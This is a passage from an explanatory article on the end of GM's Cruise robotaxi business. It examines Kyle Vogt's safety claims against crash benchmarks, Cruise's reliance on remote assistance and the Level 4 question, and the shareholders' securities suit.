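In July 2024, General Motors canceled the Origin. Vogt publicly complained that the carmaker repeatedly "fumbles" its lead in new technology, as Hogan (2024) reported in *GM 'Repeatedly Fumbles The Ball' On New Technology, Ex-Cruise CEO Says*. Vogt compared the cancellation to General Motors' abandonment of the EV1, an electric car from the 1990s.

On December 10, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. According to Panday (2024), in *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*, the company cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Barra told investors that running a robotaxi fleet was expensive and "not our core business," CleanTechnica (2024) reported. The company would move Cruise's technology and engineers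 into its work on cars that people own, including Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. General Motors finished absorbing Cruise in February 2025.

Honda, which had invested $852 million in Cruise, said it would reassess its plans to launch a driverless taxi service in Tokyo with GM and Cruise. GM's withdrawal left Tesla as the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis, as Mathews noted in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise, every American automaker except* (2024).

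Benzinga reported that Vogt posted on X that if it had been unclear before, "it is clear now: GM are a bunch of dummies." He went on to run The Bot Company, a startup developing home robots, and discussed it on No Priors' *Building Hard Tech in Hard Markets* (2025).

General Motors has since softened its position. In June 2026 Sterling Anderson, its chief product officer and a former head of Tesla's Autopilot program, said its self-driving cars would eventually be able to work as robotaxis. According to *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* (Popa, 2026), the company plans to start on highways and expand the area where its cars can drive themselves until it matches a robotaxi fleet's. Because GM is now starting with cars it can sell to individual buyers, it does not have to pay for a large fleet first.

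### Did the crash kill Cruise?

General Motors closed Cruise 14 months after the crash, when Cruise was recovering. According to The Drive, Cruise had paid its fine to the CPUC, resumed testing and signed a multi-year partnership. Harrison (2024) reports in *GM Pulls the Plug on Cruise* that its losses fell to $435 million in the third quarter of 2024, from $791 million a year earlier. If the crash alone had made Cruise impossible to keep, General Motors would more likely have closed it in the winter of 2023.

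Cruise's losses were also growing before the crash. In the first nine months of 2023, which ended before it happened, they were well above the $1.36 billion lost in the same period of 2022. General Motors bore a larger share of these losses because in 2022 it had bought out SoftBank's Vision Fund, one of Cruise's largest outside investors. Ford had shut down Argo AI, a rival of Cruise, late that year, so a large carmaker could evidently decide to leave the business without a disaster like Cruise's.

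Still, General Motors had shown little sign before October 2 of wanting to quit. Cruise was planning to expand to 15 American cities, and Barra had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. The crash and Cruise's handling of it ended that expansion, led to the departure of most of the senior managers and kept the cars off the road for months while Waymo added riders. "When you're standing still, and Waymo's moving forward—it's a big difference," David Whiston, an analyst at Morningstar, told Mathews in May 2024.

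The competition General Motors gave as a reason for leaving the robotaxi business was therefore partly a result of the crash. Cruise had spent heavily to reach new cities before Waymo, but after October 2023 it could no longer expand that way. General Motors might have stopped funding Cruise anyway, since Cruise was still losing well over $1 billion a year. But the crash made it much harder for Barra to argue that the spending was giving Cruise a lead.

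## What did Vogt claim about the safety of driverless cars, and how have the claims held up?

Vogt argued for driverless cars mainly by pointing to how badly people drive. "Humans are so bad at driving," he told Fortune in March 2023, predicting that driverless cars would dominate the roads within five years. That July, Cruise made the same argument in a full-page ad in the New York Times and several local papers. Cruise noted in the ad that crashes had killed more than 40,000 Americans the year before, and a former head of NHTSA criticized the ad, as Dnistran (2023) reported in *Cruise Ad Saying Humans Are Terrible Drivers Draws Criticism*.

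Cruise said its cars crashed less often than human drivers, and Vogt told investors that the cars had reached "Level 4," an engineering standard for automation. On March 10, 2022, he said that "from a technical standpoint, there's basically zero incremental work to get to revenue," according to a court ruling published by FindLaw, *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*.

The remark about revenue came true only in the sense that Cruise began charging passengers three months later. In December 2022 the company was still asking the CPUC to let it carry passengers at up to 35 mph and at all hours, starting with 100 cars (Cruise, 2022). It was still making heavy losses in 2023.

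### The first million miles

By February 2023, Cruise's cars had driven a million miles without a human driver, nearly all of them in San Francisco. Cruise reported that over those miles its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in similar conditions, 92 percent fewer collisions in which its car was the "primary contributor," and 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

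The cars had been in 36 recorded collisions. In five of them, a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle touched a Cruise car that was standing still. Only one collision led to a reported injury. A Cruise car was turning left when another driver came straight through a turn-only lane at more than 40 mph. Police blamed the other driver, but Cruise changed its software.

For its human benchmark, Cruise used data from ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, whose cars carried recording equipment from 2016 to 2018. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute collected the data over 5.6 million miles of driving. This had an advantage over using national statistics, which include only crashes reported to the police and so leave out most minor ones (UMTRI, 2023). But General Motors and Cruise supported the research,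 and a General Motors subsidiary owned most of the cars.

In September 2023 Cruise raised its three figures to 65, 94 and 74 percent in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. The figures rose because Cruise had adopted a higher human crash rate, 64.9 per million miles, not because the cars' record on those million miles had improved. Cruise explained the human crash rate in *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*.

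The percentages and the benchmark together show roughly how many collisions Cruise counted: 23 in all, two in which its car was the primary contributor, and three with a meaningful risk of injury. It had apparently set aside about 13 of the 36 as too slight for the human fleet's equipment to have noticed. Some adjustment of that kind is fair, since Cruise's sensors could register the tap of a hand. But the result depends heavily on that choice and on the choice of benchmark:

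| Human benchmark in San Francisco | Crashes per million miles | Cruise, counting 23 collisions | Cruise, counting all 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber trips, 2020 | 15.5 | 48% more | 132% more |
| UMTRI's fleet alone | 36.2 | 36% fewer | About the same |
| VTTI's fleet alone | 50.5 | 54% fewer | 29% fewer |
| Cruise's combined estimate | 64.9 | 65% fewer | 45% fewer |

The combined estimate is higher than the rate in either fleet because Cruise's statistical model added crashes that both fleets were assumed to have missed. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, whose work the DMV funded, object that the model may have counted some crashes twice and that the benchmark's makers chose the higher of two available rates for crashes inside the city. They add that ride-hail drivers are riskier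 than drivers in general because they are younger, more often male and on the road for longer hours. Driverless cars did more of their driving at night, when there were fewer people and vehicles to hit.

The "primary contributor" figure is even weaker. Cruise had no full count of how often the human drivers were mainly responsible for their crashes, so it assumed they were in half of them. Cruise itself judged whether its own cars were mainly responsible for each of their collisions.

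Some independent evidence supports the idea that driverless cars seldom cause the crashes they are in. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports on the more serious rear-end crashes and found that other vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead. The pattern held when Jang excluded Waymo's crashes, though far fewer crashes remained. But Jang also found a reason to distrust companies' own descriptions of crashes. A language model that read those descriptions identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was.

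Chen and Shladover made their own comparison using reports to regulators. They found that Cruise had 44 crashes in about 727,000 driverless miles from March 2022 to August 2023, or roughly 60 per million miles. Waymo had 14 per million, and human Uber drivers in 2020 had 15.5. They warn that the driverless samples are too small for firm conclusions and that driverless companies must report even trivial contacts, while Uber drivers may not.

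The figure of 60 may also be based on too few miles. GM Authority reported that Cruise had announced 3 million driverless miles by July 2023, about four times the mileage Chen and Shladover used. Some of those miles were in other cities, and some were probably trips without passengers. If the crash reports cover San Francisco driving that the mileage figures leave out, Cruise's true rate was lower. Cruise itself logged 36 collisions in a million miles, which also suggests a lower rate, though still more than double Uber's.

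Chen and Shladover's data show no clear difference in injuries between Cruise and Uber. Two of Cruise's 44 crashes involved an injury, a rate of 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.7 for Uber. One more injury crash would have put Cruise's rate above Uber's. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car, with nobody inside to be hurt, and that this accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent difference in injuries between driverless and human crashes.

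If Cruise's benchmark was right, human drivers would have had about 12 collisions with a meaningful risk of injury in a million miles. Cruise counted three for its cars, a difference that chance would rarely produce, so the small numbers alone do not invalidate its claim. The bigger problem is that Cruise helped build the benchmark, decided which of its collisions to count and judged who was responsible. Its cars may have been safer than ride-hail drivers in some respects, but Cruise had not shown that they were safer than the average San Francisco driver.

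### What one crash can prove

In its recall, Cruise estimated one similar collision per 10 million to 100 million miles. It based the estimate on a three-week review of past driving and on simulations of comparable situations, but did not include the calculation in its filing.

Cruise's exact driverless mileage by October 2023 is uncertain, but 5 million miles is a reasonable guess, given its growing fleet and the 3 million driverless miles it announced in July 2023. Cruise had also claimed nearly 5 million miles in December 2022, but most of those had a human supervisor on board, and only about 600,000 were driverless.

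A fleet that drives 5 million miles would have, on average, 0.05 crashes at a rate of one per 100 million miles, or 0.5 at one per 10 million. The chance of at least one such crash is therefore between 5 and 39 percent. Cruise was unlucky if the true rate was at the low end of its estimate, but not especially unlucky if it was at the high end.

The crash therefore does little to confirm or refute the estimate. Taken alone, one crash in 5 million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. A clean record would also have proved little, because even at a true rate of one crash per 10 million miles, Cruise would have had about a 61 percent chance of driving 5 million miles without one.

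The shareholders who later sued General Motors and Cruise used the same estimate to say that the defect would cause 82 to 820 such collisions a day. That figure assumes about 8 billion miles of driving a day, roughly the total for all Americans. It is a fair warning about putting the software in every car, but it greatly exaggerates the danger from Cruise's few hundred cars.

Cruise had not driven enough to support claims about saving lives. Koopman (2023) told a House committee in July that human drivers, including the drunk and distracted ones, have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars had a lower rate, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. Cruise had driven less than 2 percent of that. An abstract from the research organization RAND, quoted by Schneier in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, also puts the requirement in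 the hundreds of millions of miles. Cruise's million-mile report nonetheless cited a RAND projection that cars 10 percent safer than human drivers could prevent 600,000 American deaths over 35 years, and said Cruise appeared "on track to far exceed" it.

### Whether driverless cars have turned out safer

Koopman also told the committee that no independently vetted data showed automated driving to be safer than human driving. He accepted that a computer would not drink or text, but said this did not guarantee fewer deaths, since a computer could make its own mistakes, as a Cruise car went on to do that October.

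Vogt's general argument has since gained much better support, mostly from data on Waymo's cars. Waymo (2026) reported that in more than 220 million driverless miles, its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in four cities and found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

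That is strong evidence that a driverless car can be safer than a human driver, but it doesn't show much about the safety of Cruise's cars, which had different software and a different crash record. Companies are still hard to compare because they report their data inconsistently, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) noted. Even on the same federal form, Waymo reports that its driverless cars have no operator, while Cruise reported a "remote" one. Researchers who select only crashes with no operator will leave Cruise out. Jang found that all but one of the 456 crashes selected this way were Waymo's.

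### Remote assistance and Level 4

After Cruise grounded its fleet, the New York Times reported that a large staff had often stepped in to help the cars. Vogt replied on Hacker News, an online forum, that Cruise's cars were "being remotely assisted" 2 to 4 percent of the time on average in complex cities. He said this was already so low that cutting it further would save little money, and that having people review some situations was useful, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*.

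A Cruise spokesperson added that a session typically took place every four to five miles and that one adviser covered 15 to 20 cars. If each car needed help 2 to 4 percent of the time, an adviser would be helping 0.3 to 0.8 cars on average at any moment. That is manageable on an ordinary day but leaves little spare capacity if many cars need help at once, a risk Koopman raises in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*.

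Cruise said the advisers gave "wayfinding" information, such as a route around construction, and did not control the cars. The software often requested help before it was clear that the car needed any. Vogt did not regard this reliance on people as a temporary weakness. Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part* reported that when an interviewer asked whether Cruise could ever do without remote human oversight, he answered, "Why?" Another commentary, *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, argued that frequent help harmed neither safety nor the business.

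The dispute over Level 4 depends on what the advisers did. SAE, the engineers' association that defines the levels, requires a Level 4 system to do all the driving within its set conditions and to bring the car to a safe stop when it cannot continue. The standard allows remote staff to assist, but if a person steers, brakes or decides how the car should maneuver, the system is no longer doing all the driving.

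Cruise's critics alleged that remote staff told cars to reverse or make U-turns and that the cars needed those instructions. If so, some of the help went beyond Level 4. Vogt's figure does not confirm this, because it counts all assistance, including any sessions in which an adviser only identified an object. Cruise's regular reports of a "remote" operator to NHTSA do not confirm it either, because they may have meant only that someone was available.

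The cars' stops are a separate problem for the claim. Critics argued that a car stalled in traffic or blocking a fire engine had not reached a safe stop. But SAE's standard sometimes allows a stop in the lane, so whether a particular stop counts as safe depends on the circumstances.

### The shareholders' suit

Investors led by a police pension fund sued General Motors, Cruise and several executives, including Vogt, for securities fraud. They said false claims about Cruise had inflated the price they paid for General Motors shares. On March 28, 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar of the federal court in eastern Michigan ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case.

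At this stage a judge must assume that the investors' factual allegations are true and decide whether they would add up to fraud. Kumar did not find that Vogt had lied or that Cruise's cars fell short of Level 4. Her ruling, as published by FindLaw, sorted the statements as follows:

| Statements | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise was technically ready to earn revenue | Claim against Vogt survived | The defendants raised their objections too late |
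| The cars were Level 4 | Claim against Vogt survived | The alleged remote driving and bad stops would not meet the standard |
| Cruise's permits | Claim against Vogt survived | Both sides agreed that this claim depended on the Level 4 claim |
| Statements to the press after the crash | Claim against Vogt survived | He allegedly controlled them and knew about the dragging |
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Dismissed | Investors would understand this to mean no driver in the car |
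| The cars were "safer than a human driver" | Dismissed | The complaint gave no data on human drivers |

The challenge to Vogt's remark about "zero incremental work" failed on a technicality, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the remark was misleading. Barra, not Vogt, made the "safer than a human driver" statements. Kumar reasoned that people might drive just as erratically as Cruise's cars, and that she could only speculate without figures for human drivers. She did not decide whether the cars were safer or examine Cruise's million-mile comparison.

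For the statements about Level 4, the investors also had to show that Vogt probably knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were. They relied heavily on unnamed former employees, who said he reviewed serious safety risks, received monthly figures on remote assistance and got calls "almost every night" about broken-down cars. Kumar also cited his November 18 apology to staff. If the allegations were true, she thought, it would be "naïve" to put his statements down to optimism. A trial could still show that the witnesses were wrong or that the advisers never drove the cars.

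The claim about the press statements is better supported because it draws on the Quinn Emanuel report, whose findings Cruise had accepted. Vogt's lawyers suggested that Cruise was concentrating on its investigation and on regulators. Kumar found that not very convincing and saw "no legitimate reason" to keep giving the misleading account.

In February 2026, Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against General Motors and its executives. She agreed that she should not have let those claims go ahead, because they concerned statements about Cruise's readiness that other people had made. This account comes from GM's own law firm, in Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), but Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al* also records the dismissal. The reasoning does not apply to Vogt, because he is being sued over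 his own statements.

In late May 2026, the investors asked Kumar to let them proceed as a class, on behalf of everyone who bought General Motors securities in the period covered by the suit. The claims against Vogt, West and Cruise were still pending, and no court had decided whether any of the three had committed fraud.
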